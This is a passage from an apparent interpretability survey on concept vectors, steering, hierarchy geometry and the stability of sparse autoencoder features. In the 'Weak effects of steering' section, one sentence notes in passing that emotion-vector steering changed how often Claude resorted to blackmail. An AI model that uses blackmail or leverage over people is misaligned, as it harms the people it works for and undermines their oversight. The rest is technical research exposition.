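The function vector from multiple-choice prompts thus represents something like "antonym, as the answer to a multiple-choice question", and such an answer starts with a bracket. Across relations and models, invariant vectors generally had smaller effects, but these were more consistent when the format changed. A serious weakness was that they could strengthen a relation only if the prompt already contained examples of it. Neither kind of vector meets all the requirements, because function vectors have a larger causal role but invariant vectors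 apply more generally. In a related result about vectors that replace written reasoning, Seddik and Fard (2026) prove in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* that causal adequacy and stability are independent.

### Dogs and dog-like cats

Even if a vector passed every test described so far, the disjunction problem would remain. The same data fit the description "a dog detector that sometimes mistakes a cat for a dog" and the description "a detector of dogs or dog-like cats that makes no errors". If one picture in 10,000 contains such a cat, a random test set of 1,000 pictures has a 90 percent chance of containing none, and both descriptions then fit perfectly. A larger test set would show how the detector responds to these cats, but not whether the response is an error. Steering does not settle this either, because adding a vector for either concept could make a model write "dog".

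Answers that appeal to function need an account of where a function comes from. On the teleosemantic account, which Landau and Keren trace to Ruth Millikan, a state has the function of indicating something because of its history. A frog's detector, for example, evolved because it helped frogs catch food. For a classifier, that history would be its training. If training shaped a detector because it helped the network label dogs "dog", and labeling a cat "dog" counted as a mistake, then the detector's response to a dog-like cat is an error.

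The standard objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that a lightning strike creates by accident. It behaves just as the person does but has no history, so its states would represent nothing. The same would hold for a network whose weights matched those of a trained one by chance, even though both would give the same results on every test. Nicholas Shea answers that a system can acquire functions through learning and interaction as well as through evolution, so Swampman's states would start to represent things once feedback had stabilised some ways of using them. Shea also looks at the parts of a system that use a state. If later processing uses the detector's output as a sign of something that barks, and the system corrects itself when the animal turns out to be a cat, that supports "dog" over the disjunction.

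Under these theories, researchers should examine a vector's training history and its effects on later layers, as well as the inputs that activate it. This doesn't always give a definite answer. If training never penalised confusing dogs with dog-like cats, the history is consistent with the vector representing only dogs or representing both dogs and dog-like cats. Because a language model is trained to predict text, it is also unclear whether the function of its "dog" vector is to indicate dogs or to indicate passages in which words about dogs are likely to follow.

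Räz's more practical remedy is to combine several methods and use synthetic data, which can include cases that ordinary data leave out. For example, one can generate pictures of dog-like cats, see how the detector responds, and check whether the response affects the label. Each test excludes one alternative interpretation of the vector, but there are always more, such as "dog or robot dog". A specification would only need to exclude the alternatives that can occur where the system operates. There may be few of these for a program that sorts a fixed archive of photographs, but nobody can list them all in advance for a program used in constantly changing situations.

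## Do embeddings preserve the logical relations between concepts?

A vector that detects its concept, does not respond to accompanying cues and changes a model's output can still be useless for reasoning. People want formal terms mainly to draw conclusions with them. In mathematics, a group is a set with an operation that follows certain rules, such as the integers with addition. A group is abelian if the order in which two elements are combined never affects the result. Every abelian group is a group, so theorems about all groups apply to it, but a theorem about abelian groups may fail for other groups. Requirements on machines depend on the same kind of inference. For example, a rule against injuring people has to cover burning them, but a rule against burning people does not cover breaking their legs.

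Neither cosine similarity nor distance can by itself show which of two concepts includes the other, because both are symmetric. For example, cos(u, v) always equals cos(v, u). If a cosine above 0.8 meant that one concept includes another, then whenever "group" included "abelian group", "abelian group" would also include "group", which would make them the same concept.

Vectors also have lengths, which can encode an order. Suppose the vector for "animal" is (2, 0) and the vector for "mammal" is (2, 1), so that "mammal" keeps the first component of "animal" and adds a second. Their cosine is 0.89 in either order. But the projection of the mammal vector onto the animal vector is as long as the animal vector, while the projection of the animal vector onto the mammal vector is only 80 percent as long as the mammal vector. This asymmetry could support the inference from "mammal" to "animal" and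 block the reverse. Whether language models' embeddings have this asymmetry has to be tested empirically.

### A test on mathematics

Gangloff tested whether embeddings preserve logical relations using mathematical concepts, because definitions settle whether one such concept includes another, while it is less certain whether, for example, nostalgia is a kind of sadness. Of the 201 concepts, 101 are structures such as groups, metric spaces and trees, and the rest are proof techniques, theorems, properties, constructions and 18 particular objects such as the whole numbers. An inclusion graph connects the structures. For example, an arrow runs from "field" to "integral domain" because every field is an integral domain, and further arrows lead to "ring". A structure's ancestors are all the structures that can be reached by following arrows from it. The distance between two structures is the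 smallest number of arrows connecting them, regardless of the arrows' direction.

A Llama model wrote up to 90 short texts using each concept. It was told not to name the concept, but 38 percent of the texts did. Gangloff ran the texts through four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and computed centred differences of means from the activations at the last token. Gangloff also built a second set of vectors in the same way from word statistics. These statistics are counts of each word and each pair of neighbouring words in a text, weighted towards terms that few other texts use and compressed to 512 numbers. Because the second set involves no neural network, it shows how much of a result the vocabulary of the texts can explain.

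Vocabulary explained a great deal. In the models' middle and later layers, a text about a concept scored higher on that concept's vector than another text did 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With word statistics, the figure was 98%. Part of this gap comes from using only the last token, since averaging the activations over the whole text raised the models' figure to between 95% and 97%. But averaging the models' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them, already gave about 90%.

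To test inclusion, Gangloff used 97 structures and 520 pairs of a structure and one of its ancestors. For two concepts c and c′, the measure is

r(c → c′) = (v_c · v_c′) / s(c′)

where v_c and v_c′ are the concept vectors and s(c′) is the average score of the texts about c′ on their own vector. The ratio is 1 if texts about c score as high on c′ as texts about c′ do, and 0 if they score like an average text. If the vectors respected inclusion, texts about abelian groups would score high on "group".

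Gangloff found little evidence that embeddings preserve which structures include which. The average ratio for a structure and its parent (an ancestor one arrow away) was 0.72 to 0.85, and a parent had a higher ratio than an unrelated structure in about 90 percent of comparisons. But unrelated structures are usually far away in the graph, and the ratio falls with distance whether or not one structure includes the other. When Gangloff compared ancestors only with unrelated structures at the same distance, the ancestors had the higher ratio in 49 to 55 percent of comparisons, about what guessing would give. Texts about a concept therefore score high on its ancestors because the ancestors are nearby. Word statistics gave 50 percent and the same decline with distance, and the decline disappeared once Gangloff removed what word statistics could explain from the models' ratios.

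The other test checked direction. If c′ is the more general concept, r(c → c′) should exceed r(c′ → c), as it does for "mammal" and "animal" in the example with two numbers. It did in only 54 to 59 percent of pairs, and every confidence interval included 50 percent. The product v_c · v_c′ is the same in both orders, so the two ratios differ only in their denominators, and s(c′) is roughly the squared length of v_c′. When the product is positive, the test therefore measures little more than whether general concepts have shorter vectors than specific ones, and these models show no clear tendency for that.

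Gangloff concludes that concept vectors reflect how close two concepts are (the symmetric part of the structure) but not which one includes the other (the asymmetric part). The conclusion held with texts from Wikipedia and after removing texts that named an ancestor. However, the confidence intervals are wide, so the conclusion is less certain than it appears from the averages. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the interval for the comparison at equal distance ran from 43 to 66 percent, so a modest preference for ancestors is still possible.

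### Weak effects of steering

The same vectors also worked poorly for steering. Gangloff added them to activations at strengths from 0.005 to 2 times the typical length of an activation. They had an orderly effect only in a narrow range, which began between 0.15 and 0.36, depending on the model, and ended at about 0.55. Above that range, the models produced strings of connectives or stray punctuation.

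Even within the range, steering mostly affected the models' internal readings. To measure these, Gangloff had the model reread its own text without steering and recorded how strongly the text scored on the concept. On prompts unrelated to the concept, such as "How many seconds are in a week?", steering at a strength of 0.55 raised this reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but a second language model that compared the steered and unsteered texts almost always rated them equally relevant to the concept. The second model detected the difference when Gangloff inserted a single sentence about the concept that did not name it, even though this raised the reading by only 0.15. Steering changed the wording only where the concept was already relevant. In texts about a narrower concept, adding the parent concept's vector raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words.

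Emotion vectors seem much more powerful, since a strength of 0.05 was enough to change how often Claude resorted to blackmail. That comparison involves different models and measures, but Gangloff also compared the two kinds of vector within the same models, ranking all tokens by how much each vector raised their probability. The median rank of the concept's name was between 20 and 60 for emotions, and between 1,500 and 29,000 for technical mathematical concepts, where the name's first token was sometimes used instead. Gangloff suggests that an emotion affects the tone of nearly every word, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connective such as "so", which is the same for all concepts. If this is right, steering is a poor test for most concepts that people use in definitions, and comparison with a known structure is more informative.

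### What the models represent and the vectors miss

The failure could mean that the models themselves do not distinguish a general concept from a specific one. Gangloff examined this with a related asymmetric relation, whether an object belongs to a structure. For example, the integers under addition are an abelian group. The six ways of reordering three objects also form a group, S₃, but it is not abelian, because swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different order from making the same swaps in reverse. S₃ is therefore a near miss for "abelian group", since it belongs only to the parent concept, "group".

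Gangloff wrote 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c", 264 of them near misses. He trained a linear probe to predict whether a statement was true from the activation at its last token. The probe was tested on each structure after training only on statements about other structures, so it could not memorise, for example, which objects are abelian groups. It still ranked true statements above near misses about 85 percent of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 98 percent in the 32-billion-parameter one, while a probe given only word counts scored 20 percent. When Gangloff removed the information about the structure from the activations, the activation probe's performance fell below chance, which shows that it did not rely on the object alone.

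The concept vectors performed far worse on membership, with scores between 0.44 and 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. Texts about S₃ even scored higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the whole numbers. But Gangloff got better results by asking the models questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" and recording the activation at the token that completes the object's name, before the question mentions the structure. Subtracting the average activation for non-members from the average for members gave a vector that distinguished the two groups with a score of 0.82 to 0.89 for new objects. Both kinds of vector are differences of means, so the failure must lie in the choice of which texts to average, which token to read and what to subtract.

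Gangloff also tested the improved vector on texts about six pairs of objects. Both objects in each pair belong to the parent concept, but only one belongs to the narrower concept, and the vector ranked at most two of the pairs correctly. The probe did much better on such pairs, but it detects whether a whole sentence is true, so one can't copy it into a specification as the vector for "abelian group". Its success shows that the models compute membership when a sentence requires it, which fits the view of concepts as roles better than the view of concepts as stored points. This evidence is limited to objects and structures, and Gangloff did not run the same probe on statements such as "every field is a ring".

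Other limits apply to the whole study. A model generated most of the texts, the statements followed templates, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters. Several negative results rest on small samples, such as 12 concept pairs for steering. Gangloff also chose the thresholds that define the useful range of steering.

### Hierarchy as perpendicularity

An earlier study, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), found much more order. It examines the last step of a language model, which multiplies the model's final state by a vector for each token to get that token's score. The paper treats a category as a set of tokens. "Mammal" is the set that contains "dog", "cats", "Tiger" and so on, and it is subordinate to "animal" if all its tokens are also in the set for "animal".

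Their starting point is a condition on steering. Adding the vector for "animal" to the final state should make animal words more likely, but it should not make mammals more likely relative to birds, since it would otherwise be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". It follows that every animal word must have the same product with the animal vector, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". Park and colleagues then prove that

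v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

which means that whatever distinguishes mammals from animals in general is perpendicular to the animal vector. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 1) have this property. Alternatives at the same level, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a solid shape. Park and colleagues found both patterns for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 models. The concepts came from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges words by kind.

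A language model's scores stay the same if one stretches all its token vectors tenfold along one axis and shrinks its final states tenfold along the same axis. But this can change which vectors are perpendicular, so the model's behaviour doesn't determine a single set of angles. Park and colleagues use the causal inner product from their earlier paper *The Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2023). This inner product makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, like the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. They estimate it by whitening, which shifts and stretches the token vectors until they spread equally in all directions.

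According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, whitening has the side effect of making almost everything almost perpendicular. In slides for the same critique, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues report that random data produce similar results. To see how this can happen, suppose that "dog", "cat", "robin" and "goose" have the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which contain no information about animals. Represent each category by the average of its members, a simpler method than the one Park and colleagues use. "Mammal" is then (½, ½, 0, 0) and "animal" is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The product of the two is ¼, and so is the product of "animal" with itself, so the equation holds. It would also hold for a made-up category of "dog" and "goose", because perpendicularity here follows from one set containing the other. It would be better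 evidence if animal words left out of the average also had the right product with the animal vector, since unrelated vectors would not.

The example also helps explain why the two studies disagree. Gangloff used separate texts for each concept, so the texts about groups did not include those about abelian groups, and the procedure did not guarantee that the equation would hold. With Park and colleagues' estimator, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between child and parent was about −0.67; it would be 0 if the equation held. For unrelated concepts it was −0.70, and two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give −0.71. Gangloff also used activations from middle layers and concepts whose names often have several tokens, while Park and colleagues used only the vectors of single tokens at the output.

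The studies agree on the symmetric part. Slides by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) for the paper on hierarchy show that cosines between category vectors in a Gemma model follow distances in WordNet. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes such geometry to how often words appear together, which is consistent with the success of word statistics in mathematics. A direction can also be obtained by learning a map. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) fits a linear map from a concept's representation at an earlier layer to its parent's representation at a later one. This also works for names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player". A map from child to parent need not lead back from parent to child, so the asymmetry is in the map and need not be in the vectors.

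### Building the order in

Instead of looking for inclusion among vectors, one can represent concepts by objects that can contain one another. The simplest are boxes like those in the Con_spec proofs. Take two dimensions that run from 0 to 10 and the following boxes:

| Concept | First dimension | Second dimension | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 100 |
| dog | 2 to 4 | 3 to 6 | 6 |
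| pet | 3 to 8 | 1 to 5 | 20 |

The dog box lies inside the animal box, so every dog is an animal. Not every animal is a dog, because the dog box covers only 6 percent of the animal box. Dogs and pets overlap where the first dimension is between 3 and 4 and the second is between 3 and 5. This region has an area of 2, which is a third of the dog box but only a tenth of the pet box. Boxes can therefore express partial inclusion, and the degree depends on which concept is being included in the other. If a terrier box lies inside the dog box, it must also lie inside the animal box, so inclusion holds exactly across a chain of concepts, unlike approximate matches, which can become less accurate with each step.

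*Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (Clark, Lerchner and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory of this kind. A concept assigns intervals to some features and leaves the others open. A cannonball, for example, is black, round and heavy but can be anywhere. Leaving out a feature or widening an interval makes a concept more general. The closest common generalisation of two concepts keeps the features they share and gives each the smallest interval that covers both concepts' intervals. For "dog" and "pet", this is the box that runs from 2 to 8 on one feature and from 1 to 6 on the other. Its area is 30, but dogs and pets together cover only 24, so it includes some things that are neither. Clark and colleagues limit the length of intervals and drop a feature when its new interval would be too long, which turns a vague description into a simpler one.

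A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a closest common generalisation and a closest common specialisation. The system of Clark and colleagues satisfies only the first condition, because two concepts with clashing values, such as red and blue, have no common specialisation. Clark and colleagues could have added an impossible concept to serve as the specialisation of such pairs, but chose to leave the combination undefined.

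Cones, like boxes, can represent a hierarchy. *The Geometry of Meaning* (2025) places the items of a hierarchy in a three-dimensional version of the spacetime of relativity theory, where an event can influence only events inside its future light cone. In the simpler case of one space dimension and suitable units, an event at time t and place x can influence one at t′ and x′ if t′ − t ≥ |x′ − x|. If "animal" is at (0, 0), "dog" at (2, 1) and "robin" at (2, −1), both "dog" and "robin" are in the cone of "animal", but neither is in the other's. The algorithm learns the positions from pairs of words, and people or data have to supply the order of each pair.

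These constructions guarantee that inclusion behaves logically, whatever the boxes or cones contain. A box labelled "dog" that contained only cats would still lie inside "animal". The constructions also need suitable dimensions. Clark and colleagues hoped to get theirs from a kind of network that compresses images into a few numbers that vary separately, but they left open whether such networks find the right dimensions, as a question for experiments. They applied the theory only to basic perceptual concepts such as colours and shapes, and did not settle how to build "tiger" or "democracy" from them.

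### Lattices from attributes

Formal concept analysis derives an order of concepts from a table of objects and their attributes. A formal concept pairs a set of objects with all the attributes they share, provided no other object in the table has all of those attributes. Clark and colleagues reproduce a textbook table of the planets, including Pluto. Mercury and Venus are the only planets without a moon, and both are also small and near the Sun, so they form a concept with the attributes "small", "near" and "moonless". Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars form a larger concept with only the attributes "small" and "near". The smaller set of objects has more attributes, and the order supports the inference that every moonless planet in the table is near the Sun.

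In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) uses embeddings to fill in a table of which objects have which attributes. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if its embedding extends far enough along the direction. A concept is the region of embedding space where all its attributes hold. Xiong proves that these concepts form a complete lattice, but the proof works for any table of yes-or-no entries, so random directions would also produce a lattice. The experiments therefore have to show that the lattice from embeddings matches the logical relations between human concepts.

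Xiong used GPT-4o to list attributes for WordNet concepts in five domains and label which concepts had them. Xiong then computed a direction for each attribute from labelled examples and tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. F1 scores were 82 to 83 percent for animals and about 70 to 72 percent for events, compared with 45 to 50 percent for random directions.

Xiong judges whether one concept includes another using a graded measure of how many of the general concept's attributes the specific one has. If a bird flies, has feathers and lays eggs, and an eagle also hunts, then the eagle has all three of the bird's attributes, but the bird has only three of the eagle's four. The measure recovered the hierarchy with F1 scores ranging from 57 percent, for plants in Mistral 7B, to 77 percent, for animals in a Llama model. Simple averages did slightly better in the lowest-scoring case.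 Larger models improved most on abstract domains.

Both Xiong and Gangloff therefore find that models contain information about inclusion that a suitable linear method can extract. The method needs labels for particular attributes, which in this case another language model, GPT-4o, provided. If GPT-4o wrongly labels penguins as flying, a direction that makes the same mistake gets a higher score.

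### Combination and negation

A formal language also needs a way to build new concepts from old ones. Intersection is the natural rule for "and", and it correctly picks out "pet fish" as the things that are both pets and fish. Intersection also allows for concepts without real examples. In the theory of Clark and colleagues, "pink elephant" covers a region of possible inputs even if no pink elephant ever appears, whereas in formal concept analysis its set of objects could be empty.

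People can tell which animals are pet fish, and they also picture a typical pet fish as brightly coloured. Suppose the pet box runs from 3 to 8 on one dimension and from 1 to 5 on the other, and the fish box runs from 6 to 9 and from 4 to 9. They overlap from 6 to 8 and from 4 to 5. If the centre of a box represents a typical member, the typical pet is at (5.5, 3), the typical fish at (7.5, 6.5) and the typical pet fish at (7, 4.5), so a typical pet fish can differ from both a typical pet and a typical fish. But the centre of the overlap may not be where people would put a goldfish, because that depends on which fish people keep, and the two boxes don't contain this information.

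"Stone lion" is harder, because a stone lion is not a lion. If lions must be made of flesh, the values for material clash and the combination is undefined. People keep the lion's shape, replace its material and drop any properties that stone rules out, such as breathing. A rule for this has to treat the two words differently, whereas intersection gives the same result in either order. Experiments on networks mostly don't test such cases. For example, the invented shapes that Lovering and Pavlick used were simple conjunctions.

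The evidence from language models is weak even for simple combinations. Gangloff tried to rebuild the vectors of 14 mathematical structures from the concepts in their definitions. For example, a group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, so its vector might be a weighted sum of the vectors for "monoid" and "inverses". The best weighted sums accounted for about 20 percent of the target vectors, compared with 12 to 17 percent for sums of random concepts from the list. Adding the same requirement to different structures also did not move their vectors in the same direction. The steps from "monoid" to "group" and from "ring" to "division ring" both add inverses, but the average cosine between such steps was only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.17 for word statistics. These results rule out a simple linear rule, but a nonlinear one is still possible.

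Xiong got better results for generalisation than for specialisation in some examples. For "dog" and "wolf", the highest-ranked common generalisations included "predator", "canine" and "mammal". But the common specialisations of "horse" and "zebra" were "horse", "pony" and "stallion", although nothing is both a horse and a zebra. The formula may partly explain this error. Xiong's geometric definition requires a common specialisation to have every attribute of both concepts, but the graded version uses the smaller of the two strengths for each attribute, so an attribute that only zebras have, such as stripes, has little effect on the result.

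Negation raises a different problem for each kind of representation. If a single vector v_c represents a concept c, then −v_c points to whatever is least like c, rather than to everything that is not c. If "robin" is (3, 4) and "goose" is (4, 3), a goose has a cosine of −0.96 with the negated robin vector, even though a goose is not a robin. If a threshold defines "metallic", then "not metallic" can be the other side of the boundary. But the negation of a concept with several conditions is not convex. In the table of boxes, (1, 4) and (5, 4) are both outside "dog", but (3, 4), halfway between them, is inside.

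Clark and colleagues accept such regions and get correct inferences from them. For example, since dark red is a kind of red, whatever is not red is not dark red. But they exclude negated concepts from the search for new concepts, because "red" and "blue" would otherwise share many generalisations, such as "not green" and "not yellow", none of which would be the closest.

The models that Gangloff studied handle negation in sentences better than their concept vectors do. Gangloff tested the probe for true statements on 72 comparisons between statements about objects such as S₃ and the whole numbers, and half of these statements contained "not". The probe identified the true statement every time in the 32-billion-parameter model, and 66 or 68 times, depending on the layer, in the 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting a concept vector at moderate strengths made the concept's name appear somewhat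 less often. At high strengths, it raised the readings for that concept and many others, and the text became incoherent.

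## Does repeating the extraction yield the same concepts?

If two people extract a vector for "harm" from the same model and get different results, a rule that uses the vector means something different for each of them. The risk depends on the method. A difference of means involves no randomness, so the same texts, token and layer always give the same vector. Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights set by a seed, so two runs with different seeds can produce different dictionaries from identical data.

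Researchers use "stability" to mean several things. It can mean that a vector stays the same when the seed, data, prompt, context or layer changes. Some also use it to mean that the directions within a single dictionary can be told apart. "Distinguishability" is a clearer name for this last property, because a dictionary can have it even if no other run reproduces any of its directions.

### Matching two dictionaries

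The entries of a dictionary have no fixed order, so the twelfth entry of one run need not correspond to the twelfth entry of another. To compare two dictionaries, one computes the cosine between every entry of the first and every entry of the second, then pairs the entries to maximize the sum of the paired cosines. Suppose one dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other contains (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Pairing them in the order listed gives cosines of 0.6 and 0. The opposite pairing gives 1 and 0.8, so it is the better match. For large dictionaries, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possibility.

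In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on one layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed. Each entry has one direction for detecting a feature and another for rebuilding the activation. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if both directions matched the same entry in the other run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows matched directions to be about 45 degrees apart, but only 42 percent of the entries met it. For autoencoders with 131,000 entries trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30 percent did. When they compared nine runs on the small model, about 35 percent of a run's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

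Some of these unmatched entries seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated description of it scored 0.87 out of 1. The entry it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

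### Unstable entries in stable subspaces

When an entry has no counterpart in another run, that run may have missed part of the space or divided it differently. For example, suppose one run covers a plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can produce every point in the plane by adding positive multiples of at most two directions, so both runs rebuild the activations perfectly. But the nearest directions from the two sets have a cosine of 0.5, so no entry counts as shared.

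Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries active, and measured how often each entry reappeared in the other runs. About 52 percent of entries reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The unstable entries were active less than half as often as the stable ones and responded more to surface features of the text. Automated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 percent of unstable entries and 11 percent of stable ones. Removing unstable entries had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones.

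The unstable entries rarely reappeared, but the subspace they covered closely matched across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true directions lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 reliably, but entries for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. But the subspaces in GPT-2 were large, with an effective dimension of 59 to 65 percent of the whole space, so knowing the subspace narrows down a concept only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that some unstable entries may have another cause.

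When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any entries were stable across seeds, so their measure does detect the problem that Heap and colleagues found with automated descriptions.

### The case for a unique dictionary

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a unique set of features to find. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a list of M, that different sparse sums give different activations, and that the inputs cover every combination in sufficient variety. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other list of M directions can reproduce every activation exactly with as few directions per activation, and that a shorter list would sometimes need at least twice as many. Similarly, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient than a single word for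 the two together, even for someone who often sees them together, because describing a tree elsewhere would take the combined word plus another meaning "without the sidewalk".

They also prove that a dictionary too small for all the features should recover the most common ones first. This would explain why runs disagree mainly about rare features, and it also implies that features from small dictionaries should reappear in larger ones. They tested this prediction on two text embedding models. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. Between autoencoders trained on different kinds of text, 26 to 59 percent of features matched.

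These results show that disagreement between runs is limited, but the uniqueness theorem assumes that activations are exact sparse sums. Features arranged in circles, such as the days of the week, do not obviously fit that assumption. The theory also gives little reason to expect runs to agree on a rare concept, which might appear only in a very large dictionary.

### Training for agreement

Some researchers have changed the training to make runs agree. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. In a language model with 70 million parameters, the share of active entries that recurred across seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But the penalty also disabled most of the dictionary, leaving about 1,700 of 16,384 entries active in one setting. The number of shared entries therefore rose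 much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size. With the penalty, steering succeeded in 13.0 percent of attempts, up from 6.3 percent. These rates count only entries with a valid automated description, which 115 of the 300 sampled entries lacked after the change.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) changed how the strengths of the entries are computed. An ordinary autoencoder estimates them in one pass, and errors in the estimate then affect the next update of the dictionary. The new method, ConSDL, searches for the best sparse strengths for each activation separately. Because the sparsity penalty tends to make strengths too small, ConSDL then recalculates those of the selected entries without it. It also penalises entries that are active together and nearly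 parallel. Across two image models and two language models, matched entries from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.84, and their strengths had an average correlation of 0.78. These scores were 1.9 percent and 13.3 percent higher than the best competing method's score on each measure. All four models were small, and the search means that training requires more computation.

In one of their control experiments, which left out the penalty on parallel entries, the dictionary for the image model CLIP had an agreement score of 0.85 instead of 0.78, but 5,564 of its 12,288 entries were duplicates. A method can get a misleadingly high score by learning the same easily found directions many times.

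### Changing the data, context or layer

More training data also makes dictionaries more reproducible, even after the reconstruction has almost stopped improving. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. With 5 million, one type of autoencoder rebuilt activations of the Gemma 2 2B model nearly as well as the reference did, but shared only 2.2 percent of its entries with the reference. With 50 million, it shared 28.9 percent. Matching entries without requiring a minimum cosine similarity would have hidden this difference. In one pair with a middling cosine similarity, an entry for medical topics such as cancer was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code.

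Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data leads to the same dictionary if, among other conditions, there is only one best dictionary and training finds it. These conditions may fail in practice. In the GPT-2 experiments, training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the share of unstable entries to about 8 percent, where it levelled off.

Methods that use contrasting texts have no seed, but the choice of texts has a similar effect. The experiments with function vectors showed that the same relation can have nearly perpendicular vectors in open questions and in multiple choice. Even a single word's vector changes with its context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into five others, including ones about the word's category or the feelings it evokes. Each context shifted different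 words in different directions, typically 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions. Subtracting a single vector for each context would therefore not fully remove its effect. The direction varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones, which is a difficulty for concepts such as harm or justice. The relations between the words were more consistent than their positions, even across models.

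Agreement between layers is also easy to overestimate. Paulo and Belrose describe an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. The autoencoders' developers told them that every autoencoder had started from the same seed, which probably contributed to the agreement.

### Representational atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose two criteria for the basic units of a representation. The first is fidelity, which is their name for reconstruction fidelity. With m for an activation, m̂ for its reconstruction and m̄ for the average activation, it is

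R² = 1 − Σ|m − m̂|² / Σ|m − m̄|²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. The second criterion, which they call stability, is distinguishability. Let K be the largest number of units active at once, and let μ be the largest absolute cosine between two units, which they measure after adjusting the geometry to the dictionary. If

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

then no activation can be the sum of two different selections of K or fewer units. For K = 3, the limit is 1/5. To see why, suppose that two different selections of at most three units gave the same activation. Subtracting one sum from the other would leave at most six units that add up to zero. Take the unit with the largest coefficient, a. The other five have to cancel it, but each can contribute at most μa in its direction, so 5μ would have to be at least 1. If μ is below 1/5, this is impossible. Three vectors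 at 120 degrees show what can happen above the limit. They add up to zero, so the first plus the second equals minus the third, and the same activation has two descriptions.

A few unusual inputs could violate the condition for a whole dictionary, so the score is the largest share q for which it holds when K covers a share q of the activations and μ a share q of the pairs. Individual neurons had high fidelity but low distinguishability. For autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with Wikipedia text, the average scores, multiplied by 100, were as follows:

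| Type of autoencoder | Fidelity | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the standard type) | 75 | 86 |
| TopK (the 50 strongest entries) | 89 | 39 |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 95 | 98 |
| BiJumpReLU (thresholds for positive and negative values) | 97 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU, the team's own design, had the highest averages on both criteria in all eight combinations of model and data. But distinguishability depends heavily on how many entries are active. With 50 active entries, the limit is 1/99, and about 37 percent of random pairs of directions in a space of this size would meet it, which is almost the same as the TopK score. With 10, the limit would be 1/19, and about 99 percent would meet it. A high score is therefore informative only if the same few entries also rebuild the activations well.

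Distinguishability also does not measure agreement between runs. In the GPT-2 experiments, 76 to 81 percent of the entries in standard autoencoders almost always reappeared, compared with 60 to 62 percent for JumpReLU, the reverse of their order in the table.

The two criteria also do not measure meaning. Any full set of perpendicular axes for an activation space rebuilds every activation exactly and has cosines of 0 between axes, so it scores perfectly on both criteria even if nobody can say what the axes represent. Hu, Cao and colleagues accept that distinguishability is necessary but not sufficient for a unit to have a single meaning. To test the connection, they sampled ten units from each of 40 combinations of data, model and autoencoder, and judged how many of the inputs that activated each unit had something in common. Across the combinations, the results correlated with distinguishability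 at 0.71.

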